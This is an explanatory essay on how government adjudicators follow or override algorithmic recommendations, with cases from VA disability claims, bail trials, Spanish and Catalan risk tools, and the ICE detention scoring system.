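# How decision-makers use algorithmic recommendations in administrative adjudication

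## What is an algorithmic recommendation in administrative adjudication?

In administrative adjudication, government agencies rather than courts decide individual cases. An agency adjudicates when it grants or refuses a disability benefit, issues a visa, revokes a licence or orders someone held in immigration detention. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) alone processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

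The adjudicator is the official with legal power to decide the case, which depending on the agency may be a claims examiner, an immigration officer or an administrative law judge. Many adjudicators now see a computer system's output before they decide. That output is an algorithmic recommendation if it names an action for the case, such as "deny" or "release". US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence in their 2025 inventory, 445 of which the government labels "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Only some of these uses bear on individual claims.

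Agencies usually say that an algorithm provides a recommendation and an official makes the decision. Even where that is true in law, officials who are free to disagree with a recommendation may almost never do so in practice.

### One claim, from application to court

In 2022 John Cordle, a Navy veteran, claimed disability compensation for sleep apnea and restless leg syndrome, which he attributed to years of grueling watch schedules at sea. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reported his case in May 2026.

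A veteran in Cordle's position has to show a disability and a connection between it and military service. If the VA accepts the connection, it assigns a percentage rating, which sets the monthly payment. The rating stands for the average loss of earning capacity that goes with a disability of that severity, and the VA takes it from a published schedule, as Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, explained to Congress. (Sterling Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, the audit agency of Congress.)

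First, VA staff register the claim and "develop" it, which means collecting service and medical records and, if needed, ordering a medical examination. Most of the waiting happens here. In July 2026, about 80% of some 600,000 pending claims were at this stage, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. A claims examiner, known at the VA as a rater, then reads the evidence, decides whether service caused the disability and sets the percentage. The agency sends a letter with the result.

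A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask the benefits office to review it or can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where a veterans law judge decides the case, after a hearing if the veteran wants one. (In a Social Security disability case, an administrative law judge holds the hearing.) Cordle was denied three times before the Board approved his claim, which raised his rating from 40% to 80% and his benefits by $1,400 a month. If the Board had refused him, he could have appealed to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, a court outside the VA that reviews the agency's record and does not gather new evidence.

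Software can be used at any of these points. It can read the application form, fetch and sort records, summarise the file for the rater, propose a percentage or write the letter. The early uses are easy to overlook because nobody would call them recommendations. But AFGE, the union that represents many VA claims processors, complains in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that automated reading of private medical records produces errors about which conditions a veteran is claiming, and marks claims as ready to rate when they are not. When such a claim reaches the rater, software has already affected what the rater thinks the question is.

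### Rules, standards and discretion

How much of an official's judgment a tool can displace depends on how much the law leaves to that official. A rule fixes the result once someone has found the stated facts. The VA's "presumptive" conditions work roughly this way. If a veteran served in a listed place at a listed time and has a listed disease, the VA presumes the disease is connected to service, so the veteran need not prove what caused it. A standard leaves the weighing to the adjudicator. Where no presumption applies, a rater must judge whether the evidence for a connection is at least as strong as the evidence against it, and two careful raters can judge the same file differently.

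Discretion, a narrower idea than judgement, is the legal freedom to choose among permissible outcomes in light of the individual case. A rater who finds that a veteran meets the criteria for a disability benefit must grant it, so the rater has latitude only in weighing the evidence. An immigration officer who may lawfully either detain or release the same person has discretion in the full sense. A tool's recommendation on a disability claim can be wrong about what the veteran is owed, but a detention decision may have no single correct answer. An officer who simply follows the tool in that decision gives up a choice that the law assigned to the officer.

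The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that if staff rely "reflexively" on algorithmic results when they exercise discretionary powers, discretion may shift in practice from the responsible official to the system's designer. The people who chose the model, its data and its cut-offs would then gain the power that the official loses. The Conference issued this warning in December 2020 and did not base it on measurements.

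An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation shown. The administrative record is the evidence and reasons that a decision rests on and that a reviewing court sees. Caputo explains that administrative law has made agencies give reasons and keep records that outsiders can inspect because judges and legislators cannot redo an expert agency's work. If a machine output influenced a decision but does not appear in the record, the reviewing court cannot examine that output.

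### Five kinds of output

Adjudicators receive at least five kinds of algorithmic output, though people tend to speak of "the algorithm" as if it were one kind of thing.

A prediction, such as "this claimant will probably be out of work for eleven months", estimates an outcome but does not include a recommended action. An employment officer cannot decide whether to offer training from this prediction alone, because the decision also depends on what training costs and whom it helps.

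A risk score also concerns an uncertain outcome, but it reduces the estimate to a number or a band, such as "high risk", for use in sorting cases. The VA's Payment Redirect Fraud model does similar sorting, though it does not decide benefit claims. It flags changes to veterans' bank details that are likely to be fraudulent and refers them to investigators. Thomas reports the VA's estimate that one or two such changes in every 1,000 are fraudulent. Suppose, for illustration, that the true figure is 1.5 per 1,000 and that a model catches 95% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest changes. Out of 100,000 changes, it would flag about 142 frauds and about 1,000 honest changes, so only about one flag in eight would be right. That is accurate enough to help an investigator choose which changes to check, but an official who stopped the payment after every flag would harm many honest veterans.

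Some algorithms recommend a specific action instead of only giving an estimate. One US immigration tool, for instance, has recommended to officers whether to detain or release a person. To turn a score into a recommendation, someone has to set a threshold. This is a policy choice, even if it looks technical, because the threshold determines how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to prevent one person from fleeing.

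A machine-written summary or draft provides text for an official to use. The VA uses machine learning to fill in portions of draft memos on veterans' exposure to toxic substances, a job that takes a person 30 to 60 minutes. *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quotes the department as saying that the tool "does not make any decisions about the claims." That is correct as far as it goes, but because a summary names no action, a rater has nothing to override. The only way to disagree with it is to find something in the file that it left out, which means doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

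The last kind is the mandatory template, which sets the order and content of the official's reasoning but may leave the outcome open. The Social Security Administration's template for disability claims is an example. A template can make officials address a question they would otherwise skip, but it can also leave them no natural place for a consideration its designers did not foresee.

### Decision, de facto rule or input

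The same type of output, even from identical software, can have more or less power depending on how an office uses it. For example, a system might propose a disability rating of 50%. If the system sends the award letter by itself, the output is the decision in law. If a rater must approve the rating, but changing it means writing a justification and falling behind on quota, the output may be binding in practice, meaning that it is advisory in law but followed so regularly, or so hard to depart from, that it works as a rule. If the rater reads the file and forms a view before looking at the proposal, the output is one input among others.

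In some VA claims, the machine's output is itself the decision. When a veteran dies of a service-related condition, the surviving family can claim a monthly payment. Since May 2020 the VA has phased in a system that scans documents such as the death certificate and the application, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets the rules, the system can grant it, authorise payment and issue the letter with no human involvement. Otherwise, the claim goes to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers an estimated 8,100 such grants between September 2023 and August 2024.

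The available evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. Most of the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 notices omitted the findings in the survivor's favour, which bind later decision-makers. At least 190 decisions involved improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. One would expect such uniform paperwork failures from fixed rules, because a faulty template omits a document every time, while a tired examiner forgets one only occasionally.

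The VA's main example of an algorithmic recommendation used as one input among others is Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the rater. Formally, the rater's duties are unchanged. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), claims processors must still search and review the evidence, and the sheet carries a warning that the system does not check every source of medical information.

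Jason Anderson, a rater who left the VA in May 2025, seems to have taken that duty seriously. He told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed. But this is one rater's recollection, and production quotas may not leave raters enough time to check a sheet against hundreds of pages of records. It is therefore unclear whether most raters treat the sheet as an input or as something closer to a rule. In the VA's quality checks, specialists review three to five claims per rater each month to see whether the work was correct, but these reviews don't measure how far the rater relied on the sheet.

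### The Department of Veterans Affairs in late 2026

The VA listed 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, up from 229 the year before. Only 138 of them were deployed, according to MeriTalk. Another 21 were pilots, 136 were in development or acquisition, and 72 had already been retired. Twenty-eight of the 367 concern government benefits processing, and most of those were not yet in use. The table lists the main tools for claims, including the older rule-based system for survivors.

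| Tool | What it gives the official | Latest reported status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Decision Support | Summary sheet of evidence | In use for more than 170 diagnostic codes, May 2026 | The War Horse |
| Toxic exposure memo automation | Partly completed draft memo | In use, March 2026 | Nextgov/FCW |
| Survivors' claims automation | A finished grant, or nothing | In use, October 2025 | VA Office of Inspector General |
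| Ratings summarization tool | Summary of documents on a claimed condition | Pre-deployment, March 2026 | Nextgov/FCW |
| AICES, an AI agent | Index of medical and service evidence | Pre-deployment, March 2026 | Nextgov/FCW |
| Smart Ratings Recommendation | Proposed disability rating | "Paused indefinitely", May 2026 | The War Horse |

Of these, only Smart Ratings Recommendation would produce a recommendation in the strict sense, because it would give the rater a proposed rating to review and approve. The VA included it in the inventory, but the department's press office told The War Horse in spring 2026 that there was "no future release date." So as of early May 2026, the VA had not deployed it. Raters instead had software that selects and arranges evidence.

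Margarita Devlin, the senior Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) official for benefits, told a House committee in spring 2026 that "the automation will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim," as GovCIO Media & Research reported. In July Robert Orifici, the acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The VA Office of Inspector General had confirmed that the system was still granting survivors' claims without an employee's involvement in October 2025. This does not contradict Orifici's statement, because survivors' claims are not disability claims. Devlin was answering a question about veterans' claims, but if her statement that automation "will not make any decisions" also covers survivors' claims, it is wrong. The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for toxic exposure, required a modernisation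 plan explaining how the VA would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end." The Inspector General found that the plan did not fully explain the end-to-end grants.

Devlin's second clause is accurate about the survivors' system, which can only grant a claim or pass it on, but it is less reassuring than it seems. If a summary sheet omits the one medical record that ties an illness to service, and the rater trusts the sheet, the rater will deny the veteran's claim. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, reported in November that VA employees blame an automated claims-review tool for mistakes that can delay benefits or cause them to be denied.

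By contrast, the VA's own figures show that accuracy on individual medical issues rose to 93.95% over twelve months, the best in two years but below the department's 98% target. Devlin credited AI-assisted tools with helping. Neither side has isolated the tool's effect. The VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and as these new staff gained experience, accuracy would probably have changed even without the software.

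Thomas gave GAO's view to the same House subcommittee on July 13, 2026. He said the VA was "exploring" AI to further automate disability claims, including what the department calls preliminary adjudication. His main worry was generative AI, which writes text. Even its designers may not fully understand how it reaches its output, which could make it harder for users and the VA to detect errors. It can also be hard to say who is accountable for a decision, which makes things harder for claims processors and veterans who appeal. He added that GAO had made 43 recommendations on the disability compensation programme since 2021, and that the VA had fully carried out 28 of them.

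Thomas called it vital to keep a "human in the loop." His written testimony uses a definition from a Singaporean government framework, in which a person keeps "full control" and the AI only provides recommendations or input. An employee's final click is not enough to meet that definition. The VA would have to show that its raters still control the result when they work under quota with a summary already on the screen.

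## How often do adjudicators follow recommendations, and does agreement show that they are bound?

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the tool's recommendation, whatever the reason. Anyone with the case files can calculate it, but it does not measure the tool's influence, because an official and a tool working from the same facts will often reach the same result independently, especially if most cases are easy. When agencies cite the power to override the tool as evidence that their staff control the result, critics can respond that staff seldom use it, but this response relies on the agreement rate.

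Measuring a recommendation's influence requires comparing the decision an official makes after seeing it with the decision the same official would have made on the same case without it.

A high agreement rate doesn't show that a tool influences decisions, because staff might have made the same decisions without it. Suppose decisions in benefits office A match the tool's recommendations in 95 of 100 cases, but would have matched in 94 if staff hadn't seen them. In office B, decisions match in 70 of 100 cases, but would have matched in 50 if staff hadn't seen the recommendations. Seeing the recommendations added one match in office A and 20 in office B.

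Without the recommendation, the official would have disagreed with the tool in six cases in office A and fifty in office B. The recommendation changed the decision in one of the six and twenty of the fifty. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, build a formal model around what they call responsiveness, the probability that an official follows the tool when the official's own default decision would differ. Responsiveness is about 17% in office A and 40% in office B. If *u* is the share of cases that would match unaided and *J* is responsiveness, the agreement rate is *u* + (1 − *u*)*J*, assuming that nobody departs from a tool merely because it made a recommendation. An agreement rate of 95% is therefore compatible with any responsiveness from zero to 95%, depending on *u*, which agencies seldom publish.

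### Agreement rates from three public bodies

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. The score comes from yes-or-no questions, such as whether a weapon was used, and the officer then chooses protection measures tied to the risk level. Officers can raise the score by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, gives the same figure. Officials also gave this figure for The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation. The later sources may be repeating the 2014 finding, or the rate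 may have stayed the same for ten years.

Eticas may be right that the decision is "being left to an algorithm," but the 95% agreement rate does not establish it. By November 2024 VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases and rated about 85% of the women as facing little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If officers had no tool and randomly sorted 85% of women into "little risk" and the rest into "higher risk", they would still match VioGén in 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of cases. VioGén has more than two levels, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, but real officers read the file, which raises it, so the 95% does not show whether Spain resembles office A.

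One reliable use of agreement rates is to set an upper limit on how many of a tool's errors officials could have corrected. If a tool errs in 10% of cases and officials override it in 5%, at least half of its errors remain uncorrected, even if every override is right.

In Catalonia's prisons, psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter risk factors into a program called RisCanvi, which returns a low, medium or high risk of reoffending and of other harms. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether that level is right. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated that validators agree with the program in "95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, written about eleven years after the system was introduced.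 His estimate covers the risk level, not the parole or leave decision that follows. The program bases its scores on what prison staff enter, so a validator who accepts the level is partly accepting colleagues' judgement.

Even so, the estimate implies that validators cannot be relied on to catch most of the program's errors. In an official report from 2014, 43 of every 100 inmates who did not reoffend had a medium or high rating. Validators who change one rating in twenty cannot have lowered most of those. However, the department has since adjusted its cut-offs to reduce false alarms, and a medium rating is not necessarily wrong because an inmate did not reoffend.

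The Polish case is closer to benefits adjudication. Between 2014 and 2019, job-centre staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer. Software scored each entry from 0 to 8 and assigned a profile that determined which help the person could apply for, according to GISWatch. Profile I covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. People in profile III had the least chance of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and liable to discriminate. It also reports that, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

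The tool was unpopular, but HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Staff who thought the profile was nonsense could therefore leave it in place, and each such case would count as agreement. The agreement rate, which in Spain might reflect trust or shared good sense, could here reflect a procedure that left staff little choice.

### What two bail trials found by hiding the output

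To measure how an algorithm's recommendation affects decisions, researchers hide it in a random share of cases and compare those cases with the rest. They compare different cases because an official cannot decide the same case twice without being influenced by the first decision. The clearest results come from studies of American bail judges, who are not agency officials.

Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from a defendant's age and criminal history. A local formula turns the score into a recommendation either to release the defendant without cash bail or to impose conditions such as cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge took part. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from four Utah counties.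 The Utah match rates and the last two rows of the table are calculated from the published shares.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the tool, output hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Decision matched the tool, output shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Difference | 5.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Share of would-be departures that changed | about 19% | about 10% |
| Cases not released without cash bail, hidden and then shown | 25.2%, 25.6% | 81.7%, 76.4% |

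Showing judges the tool's output raised agreement by about as much in Utah as in Dane County, even though the Utah judges still disagreed with the tool more than half the time and the Dane County judge agreed with it three times in four. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that the Utah judges ignored the tool. By the measure of responsiveness, the Dane County judge was influenced more, but the recommendations were far from binding in either place. The increase in Dane County has a standard error of 2.0 points, so its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

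The last row shows that agencies can miss a tool's effect if they monitor only their overall grant or denial rates. In Dane County, the tool changed the decisions some defendants received, but the overall share of defendants who had to post cash hardly changed because two shifts cancelled out. The judge demanded cash more often when the tool recommended it (in 52% of such cases, up from 43%) and less often when the tool recommended release (11%, down from 15%).

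The Utah findings may partly carry over to agencies, because the judges decided from a paper file, with no hearing and no argument from either side, much as a claims examiner does. But an examiner usually works under a supervisor and a production quota, which could make it harder for an examiner than for a judge to depart from a recommendation.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on judges and risk tools, nearly all of it American. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In one laboratory experiment they review (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019), lay participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. They also cite Viljoen and colleagues (2019), who pooled 22 observational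 studies and found small reductions in incarceration, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

"Modest" seems right, but two pieces of the evidence for it are weaker than they look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County trial as a null result, but this is true only of the judge's error rates, which did not improve. The judge's decisions did move towards the tool's recommendations. They also write that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, 70% is how often the judge's decisions matched the recommendation when it was hidden from the judge, so the figure can hardly show how often recommendations were followed.

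### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Psychologists describe several ways people misuse advice from machines. Automation bias is deferring to an automated system despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. It includes failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is ignoring or discounting a tool's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake that people would forgive in a colleague. Selective adherence is following advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned and resisting it when it does not. An office could have a serious problem with selective adherence whether its agreement rate is high or low, because the bias lies in whose recommendations officials override.

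Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for two of these in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they read a personnel officer's short written evaluation and saw a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human consultants had, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who dismissed that teacher had given the score more weight than the written evidence. The table gives the share of participants who did this.

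| Date | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Using citizens as participants makes some sense because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers. In the first two experiments, the source of the score made no detectable difference, though a difference of a few percentage points could have gone undetected. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias.

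That conclusion holds for the comparison the experiments made, between identical advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Because every participant saw a score, the experiments can measure the effect of attributing it to an algorithm rather than an expert, but not the effect of seeing a score.

The low percentages are also consistent with the 95% from Spain, because the score and the written evidence always conflicted in the experiments. If they conflicted in only one of every twenty cases in an ordinary office, an official who followed the tool in just 5% of those conflicts would still agree with it in about 95% of all cases.

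To test for selective adherence, the March 2020 experiment gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, for some participants and a typically Dutch surname for the rest. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her under the Moroccan name and 8.6% under the Dutch one. This is suggestive but weak evidence of selective adherence. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on a two-sided one), and most of it comes from participants who believed that human experts had produced the score. In that group the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among participants who believed an algorithm had produced it. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the experiment does not support the researchers' expectation that algorithms would make the bias worse.

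The civil servants did the reverse, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0% against 8.3%). The timing is relevant because they answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm that took nationality as an input to select benefit applications for extra checks, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the human expert was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance.

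Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination, at least for a time. They think it less likely that civil servants wanted to appear unprejudiced when answering a panel linked to the government, but one survey cannot settle this. Either way, overriding a score about an imaginary teacher took no effort and carried no risk. In the scandal itself, tax employees checked the flagged applications by hand, but their review did not protect the families. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

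Interviews bring in the working conditions that the surveys leave out. Thea Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), spoke to thirteen child-protection and family-support staff in Britain and the United States about three tools that flag or score children at risk. Nine were willing to reconsider a decision in light of the tool while still using their own judgement, a mixture that Snow calls "artificing". Five described the tool as having no effect on their decisions. Only one deferred to it. (The numbers add up to more than thirteen because some people fitted two descriptions.)

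These are mostly people's own accounts, and five of the thirteen were not yet using the tool they discussed. People's accounts of their reliance on a tool can also be wrong. The one person who deferred to the tool had earlier said that even five risk flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow asked her to imagine a child with five flags whom she had met and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects she was being cautious more than trusting the tool, which is plausible because child-protection staff fear missing a case more than any other error.

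The interviews also show that a score can make a screener reconsider a case without changing her decision, an effect that comparing decisions would miss. One American screener said that a high score on a case she had meant to close "makes me think again a little bit about it", even if she did not change her mind. Giving children's files a second reading in this way could improve the work or waste a great deal of time, even if the tool never changed an outcome.

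### Why daily use may look different

The Dutch participants saw the score once, for a few minutes. A claims examiner may see a tool's output thousands of times over several years, and its effect on the examiner may change during that time.

Evidence from two American court systems suggests that the influence of algorithmic recommendations can fade. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory before trial in 2011. Stevenson (2018), as summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that pretrial release rose at once but that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts that judges in Virginia first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool and later came to rely on it less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the Virginia trend as a reason not to fear automation bias. That is reasonable for courts, but Alon-Barkat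 and Busuioc warn that officials who repeatedly use a reliable system may come to defer to it more. An examiner under quota also has a stronger reason than a judge to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

In Raji and Liu's model, officials become more responsive to a tool as they see it on a larger share of their cases, because people prefer one consistent way of working. They become less responsive as it flags more cases as "high risk" than they can act on, and as they see it make errors. Each of these factors depends partly on how researchers or managers set up the tool. For example, a judge who sees a score on only every second case may disregard the scores altogether, and a trial would then understate how responsive judges would be if every case had a score.

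Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate effects that a one-off experiment combines. They define these effects by the outcome for the person whose case is being decided, mainly with patients in mind, but the same comparisons can also be made for the decisions themselves. Suppose staff in office B matched the tool in 50 of 100 cases before they had ever seen it.

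- The *immediate effect* is the change when an official sees the output for the first time. If the match rises to 58, it is 8 points.
- The *habituation effect* is what long use adds to that. If practised users match in 70 cases, it is 12 points.
- The *global effect* compares constant use with no use at all. It is the sum of the two, or 20 points.
- The *skilling effect* is what remains when the agency takes the tool away from practised users. If they still match in 65 cases, because they have absorbed its way of sorting claims, it is 15 points.

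If the agency tested the tool on those practised users by hiding the output in every second case, it would compare 70 with 65 and report an effect of 5 points, a quarter of the true effect. The officials would still apply habits they learned from the tool when its output was hidden, so those cases would not show how they decide unaided.

Both bail trials are open to this objection, because the same judges decided cases with and without the score. A check for such spillover in Dane County found none, though Wang and Baiocchi note that the check may have been too weak to detect it. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that users' behaviour changes over time.

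They propose randomising officials instead of cases. Some officials always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. When officials cannot see the tool, the agency still runs it in the background and stores its recommendations, so that every decision can be compared with one. This design takes time and requires many officials, which large benefits agencies have.

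The VA has paused its Smart Ratings Recommendation, so it is well placed to measure how often raters reach the tool's proposed rating without seeing it. It could record the proposed ratings for some months before showing them to any rater. Once every rater has worked with such a tool, researchers can no longer measure this baseline and have to wait for the tool itself to change. Hausman was able to study such a change when a US immigration detention tool stopped recommending release.

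## What happened when a US detention tool stopped recommending release?

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it has to decide within 48 hours whether to detain that person during the case. Congress has made detention mandatory for some people, such as those with certain convictions. ICE may detain anyone else, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without one. From early 2013, ICE officers nationwide made this choice after running a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release.

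### How the program turned an arrest into a recommendation

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring from more than 1,700 pages of rules, training manuals and memos that the government released after they sued. The officer first recorded any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious illness. The program then checked whether detention was mandatory and calculated two scores.

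The public safety score came mostly from criminal databases. In the first version, the offence behind the arrest earned 2 to 7 points depending on its severity, but a charge of drunk driving or domestic violence earned 7 even without a conviction, as many as a homicide. The flight score came mostly from an interview. A spouse or child with US citizenship took off 2 points. Living with close family, six months at one address and a work permit took off 1 each, while having no stable address added 2. The program combined the scores like this:

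| Flight score | Public safety 0–4 (low) | Public safety 5–11 (medium) | Public safety 12 or more (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or lower (low) | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| −4 to 1 (medium) | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| 2 or higher (high) | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

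A fourth output, detention without bond, was at first mainly for people whose detention was mandatory or who had returned after deportation.

A man with a work permit and no criminal record who has lived for years with his wife and American daughter would have a flight score of −5, so the program would recommend release. If he had no work permit, or had one drunk-driving charge, it would leave the decision to a supervisor. According to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), the program recommended release only 0.6% of the time between July 2012 and December 2013, and ICE officials frequently overrode even those recommendations.

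The officer stated whether they agreed with the recommendation and gave reasons if they did not. A supervisor then made the final decision from a summary screen showing the two risk levels and the recommendation. Supervisors could look up the factors behind the risk levels but did not have to. They had to write a justification to override a recommendation, but not when the output was "supervisor to determine", because there was then no recommendation to override.

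Detainees could ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but many had no lawyer to help them get a hearing, and neither the detainees nor the judge saw the program's output. Evans and Koulish conclude that the recommendation often became the final decision.

### How ICE fitted the tool to its staff

In February 2013 supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. Some field offices detained everyone they encountered with a drunk-driving offence while others set a standard bond of $25,000, so any national recommendation would have conflicted with some office's practice. ICE responded in January 2014 by rescoring many offences and lowering the cut-offs. A recent conviction for drug possession, for example, went from 2 points and a low rating to 4 points and a medium one. ICE told field offices that it wanted the tool to match supervisors' decisions more closely and expected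 fewer overrides. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based these changes on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, not on evidence that people rated low risk had committed new crimes after release.

After the 2014 revision, the tool also recommended release for people with a low public safety score and a medium flight score, so the change was not harsher for everyone. The revision is still another reason to distrust agreement rates. ICE judged its tool partly by how rarely staff overrode it, and an agency that does this can raise agreement by rewriting the tool to match what its staff already do.

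Officers disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone a low risk than when it rated them a high risk. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. In the year after the 2012 election, officers dissented in about 33% of cases that the tool rated as a low risk to public safety and in 18–20% of those it rated high. Overall disagreement had fallen under the version in use before the 2016 election, when officers dissented in 17.8% of low-risk cases and just 1.7% of high-risk cases.

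Koulish and Calvo call this gap "punitive bias". The label is somewhat hasty, because officers may have known things that the tool left out. But officers' dissent also rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, while the scoring stayed the same. Changes in the mix of cases explain some of the rise, and Koulish and Calvo's model tries to adjust for them. It is hard to see why the tool would have made more errors before an election.

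In February 2015 ICE removed the bond recommendation. It also added 14 points to the flight score of anyone who had entered without authorisation after January 1, 2014, because the Obama administration had made recent arrivals an enforcement priority. The 14 points were enough for a high rating. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) report the New York field office's decisions about people it could legally release. Some of the shares below are calculated from their counts.

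| Year | Detained without bond | Detained with bond set | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| 2014 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| 2015 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 2016 | 94% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| 2017 | 97% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2018 | 98% | under 0.1% | 1.5% |

The New York office set bonds for 559 people in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, although the law still allowed bonds. The new scoring and the new enforcement priorities came at about the same time, so the table cannot show how much the missing output contributed. Still, a different mix of arrests is very unlikely to have reduced bonds to one a year. In 2018, an ICE spokesman said the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility, according to the ABA Journal, but the New York office set only one bond that year too.

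### Hausman's comparison

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) studies the 2017 change with ICE data, using a regression discontinuity in time. This method fits separate trends in release decisions before and after June 5 and measures the gap between them at that date. If everything else that affects release changes only gradually, the gap is the effect of the new software.

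Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers had almost never overridden a detention recommendation before, and they did so only slightly more often afterwards, even though many more people were now recommended for detention. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

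The chance of release halved in June 2017, but officers kept following detention recommendations at nearly the same rate, so an auditor who tracked only that rate would have noticed very little. ICE could therefore change officers' decisions by changing what the tool recommended. Officers had been much less likely to follow the tool's release recommendations, overriding them well over half the time.

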